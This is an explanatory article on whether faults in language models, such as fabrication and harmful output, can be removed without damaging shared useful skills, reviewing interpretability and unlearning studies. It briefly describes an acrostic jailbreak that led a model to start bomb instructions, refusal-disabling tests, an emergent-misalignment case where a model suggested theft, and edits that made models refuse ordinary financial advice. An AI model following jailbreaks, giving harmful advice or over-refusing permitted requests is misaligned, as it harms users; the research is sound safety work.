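# Removing unwanted AI behaviors that share machinery with useful skills

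## What it means for a fault and a skill to share machinery

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have faults that persist through a good deal of training. They produce fluent falsehoods (fabrication, or hallucination), agree with users who are wrong (sycophancy), and under some conditions deceive. Some of these faults seem to use the same internal mechanisms as skills that people want, so removing the fault may damage the skill. Shared machinery means weights, internal representations or learned procedures that help cause both an unwanted behavior and a wanted capability. Two behaviors are entangled to the degree that changing one changes the other, and separable to the degree that a developer can reduce one without changing the other.

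In a small experiment, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025, *Generalization or Hallucination?*) further trained five language models on facts about fictitious people. The training text gave everyone's home city and, for a fifth of them, the language they speak. When told only that Raul lives in Paris, a model trained this way sensibly infers that he speaks French. The researchers then built the same kind of data around an arbitrary pairing, between the country people live in and the programming language they use. A model trained on this data concludes that Raul codes in Java, even if the only fact it has seen about him is that he lives in France. In both cases the model takes the same steps, extending a pairing it has seen in some people to someone new. People call the French answer generalization and the Java answer hallucination because they know that where someone lives affects the language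 they speak and has little to do with how they program. Huang and colleagues found that as few as four training examples of each pairing, real or fictitious, could be enough for the models to learn it.

### How a language model computes

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In LLaMA2-7B, a model that Meta released in 2023 and that researchers have used in many of these experiments, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector passes through a stack of layers, 32 in this model, and each layer adds something to it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, write the step as

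h(next) = h + Attention(h) + MLP(h + Attention(h)),

where h is the vector as it enters the layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores give the probabilities for the next token.

The attention part consists of several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, for instance from a name to a pronoun. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It contains the neurons, 11,008 per layer in LLaMA2-7B. Each neuron computes one number from the incoming vector and adds its own fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by that number. Training sets the weights, the numbers that govern all of these steps, and they stay the same from one question to the next. Activations are the temporary numbers that the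 weights produce for one text. To change a model's behavior, a developer can intervene on either the weights or the activations.

Most neurons stand for more than one thing, because text has far more properties worth tracking than a model has neurons. Training tends to give each property (a "feature") its own direction in the space of activations. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles, which is good enough as long as few features are active at once. This packing, known as superposition, means that one neuron takes part in many features and one feature extends over many neurons. Chen and colleagues found that the neurons most involved in safe behavior in a LLaMA2 model promoted words unrelated to safety. One promoted words about food, another conjunctions, and another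 closing brackets.

Switching off a single neuron is therefore likely to disturb several things at once, so many researchers look for directions instead. *Do I Know This Entity?* describes a search with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The search found directions that indicate whether the model recognizes, say, an athlete or a movie.

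### Capability and disposition

A model that gives a wrong answer may be unable to give the right one, or it may be able to and give the wrong one anyway. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because their account does not require the model to be an agent. A disposition is what a model tends to do in a given situation, among the things it can do. People who build AI evaluations usually call this a "propensity", as do Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, who also distinguish it from what a system can do.

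The two also behave differently when one measures them. In the standard statistical model of test-taking, the chance of success on a task rises steadily with capability θ:

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharp the transition is, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More capability never hurts. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

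P = A · σ(a(θ − b_low)) · σ(a(b_high − θ)),

with A a scaling factor. Success is now likely only when θ lies between the two limits. Their illustration is risk aversion, where a reckless system and a paralysed one both choose badly. They also measured "ultracrepidarianism", the tendency to answer questions on matters one knows nothing about. A model with too much of it fabricates, and a model with too little of it declines questions it could have answered. For a fault of this kind the right amount is not the least possible amount, and a method that simply pushes the tendency down as far as it will go can overshoot.

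Removing a disposition can also leave the capability in place. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which would need training. Whether a remaining latent capability matters depends on what the developer is trying to remove. If the target is a fact, such as a step in making a nerve agent, the developer wants the capability itself gone. For tendencies that show up across every subject, such as flattery or lying, the developer wants to remove the disposition but keep the understanding, because a model that no longer lies should still be able to spot a lie in someone else's email. Skills such as programming fit neither category well, since nobody can write them out as a list of facts.

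### Five senses of "shared"

The claim that a fault and a skill share machinery can mean at least five things, and a remedy that suits one may be useless or harmful for another.

Sometimes a fault and a skill share a training incentive. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) links fabrication to such an incentive, since a model in training must always guess the next word. That pressure leads the model to learn facts, and also to make plausible guesses where it has no facts to draw on. This doesn't imply that knowing and fabricating use the same parts of the finished network. The natural remedy is to change the incentive, for example by rewarding "I don't know", but this helps only partly. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) notes that models allowed to abstain still produce confident falsehoods and also refuse legitimate questions.

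In Raul's case, the same learned procedure produces both the Java and the French, so deleting it would remove both. The procedure lacks information about which pairings are meaningful, so the more promising remedy is to change the data, for example by adding examples of people in France who program in other languages.

A fault and a skill can also use the same representation. Anthropic traced what happened inside the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku when a prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words. The model began to write bomb-making instructions. Features that promote correct grammar and self-consistency then pushed it to finish the sentence, even after it had detected that it should refuse, and it refused only in the next sentence. The model uses those features in every well-formed sentence it writes, so subtracting them would probably stop the bomb instructions but also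 ruin its prose. It makes more sense to strengthen the refusal signal until it can interrupt a sentence.

The same neurons can serve two behaviors, with different activations for each. Chen and colleagues trained some copies of three models to be harmless and others to be helpful, and picked out the neurons whose activations changed most in each case. About 15,000 neurons were on both lists. The researchers then copied the activations of only these shared neurons between versions. In LLaMA2-7B, activations from the helpful version made the harmless version more helpful (up 9.3 points on an automatic score) and less safe (9.7 points worse on a score for harm). Copying in the other direction did the reverse, and the other two models showed the same pattern. Removing the neurons would presumably hurt both behaviors, so a remedy has to control when each set of activations applies. However, the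 training method only rescaled activations and left the underlying weights unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning has more freedom and might find a solution with less conflict between helpfulness and safety.

In the last sense, the output is the same and only the context makes it good or bad. An explanation of how a virus enters human cells helps someone design a vaccine and may help someone else design a pathogen. Inspecting the model's internals can't distinguish these uses, so the remedy has to depend on who is asking and why. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an experimental method, developed with the research company AE Studio, that routes each category of risky knowledge into its own module during training. The developer can then delete a module from the public version of the model and keep it in the version for a vetted laboratory. Some capabilities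 may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly, according to the same post.

### Removal cost, context gating and three ways to intervene

Judging whether it was worth reducing an unwanted behavior requires measuring both how much the behavior fell and how much wanted performance was lost. When Chen and colleagues copied the harmless settings into the helpful version of LLaMA2-7B, harm fell by 12.9 points and helpfulness by 3.5.

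Context gating keeps a mechanism but changes when it runs. This can preserve the useful skill, but only as reliably as the signal that controls the gate. Claude already has such a gate. Anthropic found a circuit, meaning a chain of connected features, that is on by default and makes the model reply that it has too little information. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates a feature for known entities, which suppresses the default, and the model answers. For the unknown name Michael Batkin, the default stays on. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" feature by hand, the model quite consistently made up the claim that Batkin plays chess. The gate also fails without interference, typically when a name is familiar but the model has no other facts about the person.

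Developers have three main ways to intervene on a trained model:

- Unlearning changes the model so that it no longer has certain knowledge or abilities, often through training that penalizes correct output on the target material. The usual worry is that the knowledge is still there underneath: in Anthropic's tests, a small amount of further training restored what one such technique had suppressed.
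- Steering adds or removes a direction in the activations while the model runs, with the weights unchanged. It is easy to switch on and off, but it affects everything else that depends on that direction.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further on a chosen set of data or rewards. The developer picks the behavior to reward, and the training process determines which mechanisms change to produce it.

### Early removal results

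The first attempts to remove a behavior precisely gave grounds for optimism. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) tried to stop GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, from generating toxic text. They represented the model as a graph of 158 nodes (its input, output, attention heads and MLPs) and 11,611 edges, each carrying one node's output to another. They then used an automatic search to find a few edges whose removal would worsen the model's predictions of abusive forum posts without worsening its predictions of ordinary web text. They ablated the 12 edges this search selected by replacing the signal along each one with zero.

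Cutting the 12 edges lowered the average toxicity of the model's continuations of toxic prompts from 0.453 to 0.328 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the prompts that had drawn the most toxic continuations, toxicity fell from 0.944 to 0.567. Loss on ordinary web text, which measures how badly the model predicts it, barely changed (4.264 to 4.280). Fine-tuning toward the same goal cut toxicity much further, to 0.009, but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text that followed a toxic passage. Loss on that text rose from 4.617 to 7.402 after fine-tuning, compared with 4.623 after cutting the edges.

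The removal was therefore partial, and it did little damage to other behaviors. But Li and colleagues defined success as sparing behaviors whose examples don't overlap at all with examples of the unwanted behavior. That definition leaves out skills that involve some of the same text, such as continuing a court report that quotes abuse, and these are the skills most likely to share machinery with the fault. They checked that the model stayed coherent after toxic text, which is a fair test of one closely related skill, but not whether it could still recognize abuse. Loss on unseen toxic text rose only from 4.954 to 5.027, so the model could predict abuse about as well as before, even though it wrote less of it. This suggests that the cut changed the model's disposition and left the capability in place.

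A year later, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) reported a much larger effect in a larger model, LLaMA2-7B, in *Model Surgery*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, which distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with about 90% accuracy. They then added a multiple of the probe's direction to each of the 16,384 rows of MLP weights that pointed most nearly opposite to it, changing about 1% of the model's weights. Toxicity fell from 51.4% to 5.17% on a standard set of provocative prompts, and from 79.1 to 39.9 on another benchmark. The average score on four tests of mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and multilingual question answering fell from 35.9 to 34.9.

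Other methods in the same comparison also reduced toxicity, but their effects on ability varied widely. Subtracting a toxicity direction from the activations cut toxicity from 51.4% to 15.9%, but the average ability score fell to 21.6. Fine-tuning on human preferences cut toxicity to 8.5% and kept the score at 35.6. It preserved slightly more ability than the surgery did, but took nearly seven hours of computing, compared with half an hour for the surgery.

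Wang and colleagues attribute the small loss of ability to geometry. The toxicity probe lay almost at right angles to the activations that the ability tests produced, with cosine similarities between 0.02 and 0.07 (0 would be an exact right angle), so the edit hardly changed them. This explanation is good, but it also limits the result, because arithmetic and general knowledge were never the skills most at risk from a toxicity edit. Content moderation would be a harder test, since a moderator depends on the same distinction that the probe picks out, but none of the benchmarks measured content moderation.

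## How researchers test whether two behaviors can be separated

Researchers use four main kinds of evidence to test whether a fault can be separated from a skill that closely resembles it. From weakest to strongest, these are correlation between outputs, similarity between directions, overlap between subspaces, and ablation with a control.

### From correlation to ablation

The easiest test is to check whether two behaviors rise and fall together across many prompts or many versions of a model. It requires no access to the model's internals, but a correlation can have many causes. For example, in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) deleted weights that models use to write harmful text. The versions whose harmfulness fell most also tended to show the largest rise in refusals (a correlation of 0.656). With refusal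 disabled, the deletion still reduced harmfulness steeply in the models with full safety training, so the rise in refusals explained only part of the drop.

With access to the activations, researchers can compare directions. If u is the direction that goes with one behavior and v the direction that goes with another, their cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size (one divided by the square root of 4,096). A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far beyond chance, even though it looks small. The drawback is that a cosine describes only one place in the model. Two directions at right angles in one layer may feed the same neurons in the next.

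A behavior may also depend on many directions at once, in which case it makes more sense to compare subspaces, meaning all the combinations of a set of directions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, do this for the changes that training makes to a model's weights. For each of two changes, V and W, they find the fewest directions that account for a chosen share of the total. They collect these directions as the columns of two matrices, Q_V with k_V columns and Q_W with k_W columns, and compute the "mode subspace overlap":

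MSO = ‖Q_Vᵀ Q_W‖² / min(k_V, k_W).

The numerator adds up the squared cosines between every direction in one set and every direction in the other. The result is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. Random subspaces also overlap, by max(k_V, k_W)/d on average, where d is the number of dimensions. Two random sets of 400 directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions would score about 0.1, so only the excess over that figure is meaningful. Even a large excess shows only that the two kinds of training moved the weights in similar directions, not that either behavior depends on the shared part.

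To find out what a behavior depends on, researchers damage part of the model and see what changes. A good ablation experiment measures both behaviors before and after the damage, then repeats the damage on a comparable part that isn't thought to be involved. As a control, Orgad and colleagues deleted random weights, matching the targeted deletion in the size of the weights and the number taken from each matrix. This changed neither harmfulness nor general ability, so the effect of the targeted deletion came from the choice of weights, not the amount of damage.

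### What damage can prove

If an ablation removes flattery but leaves arithmetic intact, the two may have separate machinery, or flattery may simply be more fragile, so that damage anywhere would impair it first. Neuropsychologists faced the same problem with brain injuries and looked for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs A and spares B, and another impairs B and spares A. For example, some patients can repeat a phone number back but form no lasting memories of the day's events, while others have the opposite problem. A difference in fragility can't explain both patterns, so the two kinds of memory must rely on at least partly different machinery.

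Orgad and colleagues found a double dissociation between writing harmful text and refusing to write it, meaning that either ability could be removed while the other remained. Deleting one set of weights from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B lowered its harmfulness score from 0.55 to 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a test that bypassed refusal. In ordinary use, the model's refusal rate rose from 85% to 99%. Deleting a different set of weights lowered the refusal rate to 6%, but the model still wrote harmful text fluently.

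Two behaviors can show a double dissociation and still share some machinery. Both may depend on a third part that neither ablation affected, as reading and listening both depend on knowing the language.

Damaging part of a model also shows only that a behavior needs that part, not that the part is enough to produce it. To show sufficiency, researchers have to put the part into a model that lacks the behavior and see whether the behavior appears. Chen and colleagues came closer to this when they copied neuron activations from one version of a model into another. An ablation that changes nothing is also ambiguous, because other parts of the network may have taken over the function of the ablated part.

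### Weight updates in which safety and skill move together

Fine-tuning a model for a new task can erode its safety training, even if the new data are harmless. Some defenses assume that safety training moves the weights in a distinctive set of directions, which a developer could then protect. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption by looking for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

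They started from the alignment update, which is the difference between a model's weights after and before the training that makes it helpful and harmless:

Δ_A = W_aligned − W_base.

A singular value decomposition ranks the directions of this change by how much of the change lies along each. The top k directions are the columns of a matrix U and span the candidate safety subspace. The matrix P = UUᵀ projects any later change Δ onto this subspace, so PΔ is the part of Δ inside it and (I − P)Δ is the part outside.

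The researchers fine-tuned some copies of each model on 20,000 mathematics problems and others on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, and kept only the part of each update inside the subspace. The subspace captured the same share of both updates, and no more than random directions did, whereas a subspace specific to safety should have captured more of the harmful update. For both tasks, the part it captured affected behavior more than the part captured by random directions. In Llama 3.2 1B, keeping the top quarter of the directions gave 21% accuracy on a mathematics test, compared with 16% or 17% for random choices. Harmfulness, which another model scored from 1 to 5, was 3.29, compared with 3.05 to 3.11 for random choices. These seem to be directions in which any training has a large effect.

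A more realistic experiment simulated contaminated customer data with a training set of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. In Llama 2 7B, this training raised mathematical accuracy from 20% to 30% and harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. The researchers then removed the part of the update inside the candidate subspace, hoping to remove the harm and keep the mathematics. The more they removed, the more both accuracy and harmfulness fell. In the version where harmfulness was down to 1.91, accuracy was down to 23%, so harmfulness had lost 87% of its rise and accuracy 70% of its gain. Projections based on random directions produced exactly the same harmfulness and accuracy, so the difference between those percentages can't be attributed to the supposed safety directions.

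Safety could still have had its own subspace elsewhere. If so, training that adds safety and training that destroys it should both move the weights within that subspace, so their updates should overlap more with each other than with the update from training on mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues did not find this in any layer of any model. The harmful update overlapped most with the mathematical one. Both started from the aligned model, but a shared starting point was not necessary for the largest overlap. In models that the researchers had tuned for safety alone, the mathematical and safety updates overlapped most, although they had different starting points.

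Comparing activations gave a similar result. The model's internal states on two sets of harmful prompts were not consistently more similar to each other than to its states on mathematics problems. In the two models they tested, the researchers also ruled out the simpler explanations that the model had broken down or begun to refuse everything. Scores on a general knowledge exam stayed within about a point under every projection, and refusals of harmless prompts stayed between 3% and 6%.

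This is good evidence against defenses that derive a safety subspace from a training update. The experiments cover only linear subspaces, so they don't rule out separating safety from skill by other methods. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along a single direction can control refusal in a particular model, but they doubt that such directions form a stable subspace specific to safety.

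### A few weights that harmful text depends on

Orgad and colleagues looked for individual weights instead of directions. For each weight w they computed a score,

I(w) = w · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the model's loss on a harmful response. Setting w to zero changes the loss by roughly −I(w). A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2, for example, has a score of −0.1, so deleting it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the model worse at writing the response. A weight with a positive score does the opposite and holds the response back. An earlier form of the method looked only at the size of the score, which lumps the two kinds of weight together.

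The researchers averaged the scores over 412 harmful responses and listed the weights that contributed most to them. They made a second list from 412 ordinary tasks, and deleted only the weights on the first list that were not on the second:

S(p, q) = S_harmful(q) − S_useful(p),

where q and p are the percentages of all weights that go on each list. In the three main models (Llama 3.1 8B and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5), the deleted weights came to between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the total. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 weights.

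With refusal disabled, the deletion could cut harmfulness by 82% in Llama, 95% in the smaller Qwen model and 91% in the larger one, while lowering scores on a trivia test by at most 5 percentage points. Those figures come from requests of the same kind as those the researchers used to choose the weights. The harshest test used 150 requests from another collection, again with refusal disabled. Llama's harmfulness score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the larger Qwen model still scored 0.46, so much of the ability to write harmful text remained.

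The removal lowered scores only slightly on most benchmarks. Llama's score on the trivia test fell from 68% to 64%, and its average on a set of reasoning tests fell from 63% to 58%. It also lost some ability to follow instructions. The models' responses to harmless questions close to forbidden topics got much worse, which the standard benchmarks did not show. On ordinary requests for financial advice, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models usually still answered, but the smaller one apologized first in 73% of cases.

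Content moderation requires a model to recognize harmful content without producing it, an ability that earlier work on toxicity edits did not test. Orgad and colleagues asked the edited models to judge whether requests were harmful and to explain why. At first the models mostly refused to explain. Once the researchers bypassed the refusals, Llama's explanations scored 4.2 out of 5 for quality, down from 4.6 before the edit. Llama still recognized practically every harmful request, but it called 32% of harmless ones harmful, up from 2%. The smaller Qwen model's accuracy fell by about ten points on both harmful and harmless requests. The models thus largely kept their understanding of harm after losing the ability to write harmful content, although Llama's error rate on harmless requests would make it a poor moderator.

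Further training on 30 harmful examples restored much of the model's ability to write harmful text, although some of the new answers looked like harmful instructions but lacked the substance. This suggests that the deletion had disrupted the model's ability to turn knowledge into text but left most of the knowledge in place.

### What the same method could not separate

Orgad and colleagues also tried the method on factual knowledge, using 1,000 trivia questions, to check whether it could cleanly remove any ability. If it could, its success with harmful text would be weak evidence about how models organize harm. In all three models, however, the ability to write harmful text fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy. Recalling facts seems to rely on machinery that many other abilities also use.

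The researchers could remove harm recognition from the smaller Qwen model and leave most other abilities largely intact. In Llama, however, harm recognition, trivia scores and coherence declined together as the researchers deleted more. Two abilities that are separable in one model may therefore not be separable in another.

Different kinds of harm were hard to separate. Deleting weights chosen using malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. This is convenient for a developer who wants to remove all of them, but less so if the developer wants to block malware and still offer adult fiction.

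How well the two behaviors could be separated also depended on training. The researchers applied the method to six of the public checkpoints from successive stages of training for OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness they could achieve without lowering the trivia test score by more than 5 percentage points.

| Stage of training | Refusal mechanism present | Refusal mechanism disabled |
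|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on general text | 37% | not tested |
| Further pretraining ("midtraining") | 46% | not tested |
| Training on long documents | 70% | not tested |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| Training on preferences between answers | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

After fine-tuning on example answers, most of the apparent separability came from refusal and disappeared when refusal did. After training on preferences, most of it no longer came from refusal. Safety training may first teach a model to refuse and then gradually reorganize the machinery behind the refusals. But the training stages also differ in other ways, and Orgad and colleagues note that only a controlled training experiment could establish what caused the change.

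### Separating a lesson from its spread

Orgad and colleagues also used the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. For example, one model fine-tuned on bad medical advice told a user who was fed up with their husband to consider stealing from him.

The researchers fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. They had it answer another 1,000 prompts and used its answers to find the weights that mattered most. They then deleted those weights from the original model and fine-tuned it on the same 5,000 examples. The edited model learned to give bad advice on the subject just as well as the unedited one had, but the misbehavior spread much less to other subjects. Deleting random weights did not have this effect. The method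 often worked even when the researchers identified the weights using one subject and fine-tuned the model on another.

What a model learns from its examples can be separated, at least in part, from how far it extends the lesson. Deleting the weights usually did little harm to other skills, but deleting the extreme-sports weights noticeably hurt the smaller Qwen model's programming. Emergent misalignment and harmful answers to harmful requests both look like harmful behavior to a user, but they seem to depend on largely different weights, since deleting the weights behind the harmful answers only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment.

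### Whether different data lead to the same weights

If a behavior has its own region in a model, researchers should find the same region whichever examples of the behavior they use. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* In their view, a "safety region" must meet three conditions: changing it affects safety, the change leaves other abilities intact, and researchers find the same region using different safety datasets. Earlier studies had examined the first two conditions but mostly neglected the third.

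Li and colleagues tested four published methods for finding the parts of a model responsible for safety, whether single weights, neurons, whole layers or the small add-on matrices used in efficient fine-tuning. They ran the methods on ten datasets of harmful queries and scored the overlap between the resulting regions by dividing the number of components common to all ten by the number that appeared in at least one. Identical regions would score 1. Most scores for the weight and neuron methods fell between 0.28 and 0.72. The add-on matrices scored between 0.39 and 0.45 in two models and only 0.01 in a third. The researchers could not reproduce the published whole-layer method well enough to identify a region.

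Overlap scores dropped further when the researchers excluded components that also mattered for ordinary tasks. For neurons in Llama 2 7B, the overlap fell from 0.62 to 0.16. Much of what the ten regions shared was therefore general-purpose machinery, which is roughly what one would expect if a model must understand a harmful request before refusing it.

These scores are low compared with a perfect match but high compared with chance. In one test, the researchers selected the top 1% of weights ten times and got an overlap of 0.29, or 0.18 after excluding the generally useful weights. Ten random selections of 1% would have practically no weight in common. So there seems to be a common core of weights, surrounded by a large fringe that changes with the data. The overlap seemed to level off as the researchers added nine datasets from one source, but adding a tenth from another source cut it by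 another 24%.

Low overlap also doesn't prove that a behavior has no separable machinery, since different sets of weights may do the same job. Orgad and colleagues left their top-ranked weights alone and deleted the next-ranked ones instead. This also reduced harmful text, though by less than deleting the top-ranked weights did, and in Llama it impaired instruction following more. A region found this way is one place where researchers can interrupt the behavior, and there may be others.

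### Searching for a separable change

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, drop the search for an existing region and train a small change that removes one ability. To each weight matrix they add the product of two thin matrices, BA, which restricts the change to two independent directions per matrix (it has "rank 2"). Training then shrinks the gap

log p(correct answer) − log p(wrong answer)

on the target task, for example until the model no longer prefers "bonjour" to "adios" as the French for "hello". Another term in the training objective penalizes any effect that the added matrices have on ordinary text.

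In Llama 3.2 1B, SCALPEL lowered accuracy by 20 to 43 percentage points on five abilities, including translation and moral reasoning. The average score on a broader set of 24 kinds of task was 0.50 before the change and between 0.47 and 0.50 after it. The largest drop was on a test of working out which person in a sentence receives something. Fu and colleagues compared these results with those from eight methods that locate important components, adding noise to the components each method found. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 11.1 to between 20 and 210 with the added noise, but only to 11.2 with SCALPEL. In six models from different developers, SCALPEL lowered accuracy on common-sense questions by 10 to 38 points.

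The comparison makes SCALPEL look somewhat better than it should, because adding noise is a crude way to remove anything. The removal was also partial, since a model that loses 20 points on choosing between two translations can probably still translate a good deal. An average over 24 tasks can also hide a sharp loss on one closely related task. Fu and colleagues caution that the two directions they find are enough to disable an ability, but may not be the only ones that would work or the smallest set that would.

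### Why the results differ

SCALPEL and the weight deletion method both look for a change that damages one behavior and spares another. SCALPEL separates abilities fairly well even though it works with a handful of linear directions, so looking at directions instead of single weights doesn't always make behaviors appear entangled. It can contribute, though. Ponkshe and colleagues rank directions by how much training changed the weights along them, which would hardly register a few thousand crucial weights that changed only slightly. They also took their directions from training that wasn't meant to separate behaviors. Their result shows that ordinary training doesn't sort safety and skill into separate directions, but someone might still find a separating change by looking for one.

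The studies also targeted different behaviors. Li and colleagues compared regions that support refusal, whereas Orgad and colleagues deleted weights that help to write harmful text. The double dissociation showed that each behavior can be disrupted without disrupting the other, so the same model can have an unstable region for refusal and a compact one for harmful text.

Model size probably also matters. Orgad and colleagues tested their method on four sizes of Qwen2.5 and could not separate harmful text from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters. They could at 7 billion, but with a significant loss of general ability, and the 14- and 32-billion versions were the most separable. All the models in which Ponkshe and colleagues found entanglement had 7 billion parameters or fewer. Nobody has yet run their projections on the larger models or varied size alone across all the methods, so it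 is unclear how much of the disagreement size explains. SCALPEL's results in a 1-billion-parameter model suggest that other factors matter too.

For anyone who wants to remove a fault, the most important difference is the choice of data to preserve. The deletion experiments protected useful weights using ordinary tasks from a general instruction dataset, with safety-related examples excluded. The models mostly kept their trivia and reasoning abilities, but Llama lost its ability to give harmless financial advice, which lies close to requests that models learn to refuse. Adding financial questions to the protected set might have preserved that ability, or it might have also protected some of the weights behind harmful text and made the removal less effective. Only the second result would be a sign of real entanglement, and Orgad and colleagues did not run that experiment.

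A convincing test has to try to preserve the useful skill closest to the unwanted behavior and measure whether that skill survives. For this reason, some unlearning researchers vary how entangled the target is with what they want to keep, and steering researchers have built benchmarks for side effects. In a test on flattery, the examples used to preserve the skill would have to include warm praise for work that deserves it.

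## Fabrication and the ability to generalize

The useful skill closest to fabrication is inference beyond known facts, as when a model works out from Raul's living in Paris that he speaks French. Huang and colleagues call this skill out-of-context reasoning and argue that the same mechanism produces many fabrications, which would make the two hard to separate. Other researchers argue that models fabricate because they answer questions when they should admit ignorance, a habit that training could change without affecting how models generalize.

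### True and invented rules

Huang and colleagues write each piece of knowledge as a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (Raul, lives in, Paris). A rule connects one triple, the fact, to another, the implication. For example, anyone who has (lives in, Paris) also has (speaks, French). The model is tested on the implication with a prompt that doesn't repeat the fact, so it has to use what training stored in its weights.

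Each dataset had 100 invented names and five rules, with 20 people per rule. The training text stated the implication for four of the 20, and the researchers tested the models on the other 16. One dataset paired cities with their real languages. The other four used invented rules, for example that people born in a certain country program in Assembly, or that people in Paris speak Mandarin.

To score a model, the researchers ranked the dataset's ten answers (five facts and five implications) by the probability the model gave them, and noted the position of the answer that the rule predicts. The table shows the average position, where 0 is the top.

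| Model | City and language (true) | City and language (shuffled) | Country and programming language | Profession and disliked color | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

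A model that had learned only that the answer should be a color, and picked one at random, would average 2. A random ordering of all ten answers would average 4.5. Compared with these baselines, all five models learned the true rule almost perfectly and most of the invented rules at least partly. But some of the invented rules were barely learned, and Qwen2 failed to learn two of them. The researchers tried six learning rates for each model and rule and reported the best result, so the table shows how well models can learn an invented rule, not how often they do in ordinary training.

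The effect also appeared with real people. The researchers took 500 names from PopQA, a large set of factual questions, and randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports. The average positions ranged from 0.68 to 3.30, compared with 4.5 for a random choice among the ten sports.

### Why training fills in the missing entry

To find the cause, Huang and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer, a single attention head and no MLP. Its value matrix W_V compresses what the head has gathered about the subject and the relation, and its output matrix W_O turns the result into a score for each possible answer. Only the product of the two matrices affects the output, so theorists often replace them with one combined matrix, W_OV = W_O W_Vᵀ. The two versions can compute the same functions.

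But the two versions don't learn the same things. The researchers trained both on 80 subjects and 20 rules. Each rule covered four subjects, and the training data included the implication for only one of them. Both versions learned the training data perfectly. The version with separate matrices also got the unseen implications right, while the combined version left the corresponding weights at zero, so its answers there were no better than chance.

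The reason is that many different weights fit the training data, and gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights) tends toward small ones. What counts as small depends on the version. With the combined matrix, training favors a small Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With separate matrices, it favors a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Each singular value measures the strength of one independent pattern in the matrix, so a small sum favors matrices with few patterns. The two versions differ because

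‖W‖\* = min ½(‖W_O‖² + ‖W_V‖²), over all pairs with W_O W_Vᵀ = W,

where ‖W‖\* is the nuclear norm and the norms on the right are Frobenius norms. Keeping the two factors small therefore keeps the nuclear norm of their product small.

A two-by-two example, which is not from the paper, makes the difference concrete. Let the rows stand for Alice and Raul and the columns for "lives in Paris" and "speaks French":

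[[1, 1], [1, x]]

The training data fix three entries and leave x open. The Frobenius norm is √(3 + x²), which is smallest at x = 0, so the combined version leaves the entry blank. For x up to 1, the nuclear norm is √(4 + (1 − x)²). It falls from about 2.24 at x = 0 to its minimum of 2 at x = 1, where the two rows are identical and the matrix contains a single pattern. Training with separate matrices therefore fills in the 1. The calculation doesn't depend on what the columns mean, so x would still be 1 if the second column were "codes in Java".

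Huang and colleagues proved a general version for the one-layer model with its attention pattern held fixed. Training pushes the score of each correct answer above the scores of the wrong ones by a margin of at least 1. For the unseen implications the margin is at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1),

where m_train and m_test are the numbers of people per rule with and without the implication in the training data. With four and 16 people the margin is at least 0.5, and it stays above zero even if only one person has the implication. This fits the finding that a few examples are enough, although nobody has extended the proof to models with many layers.

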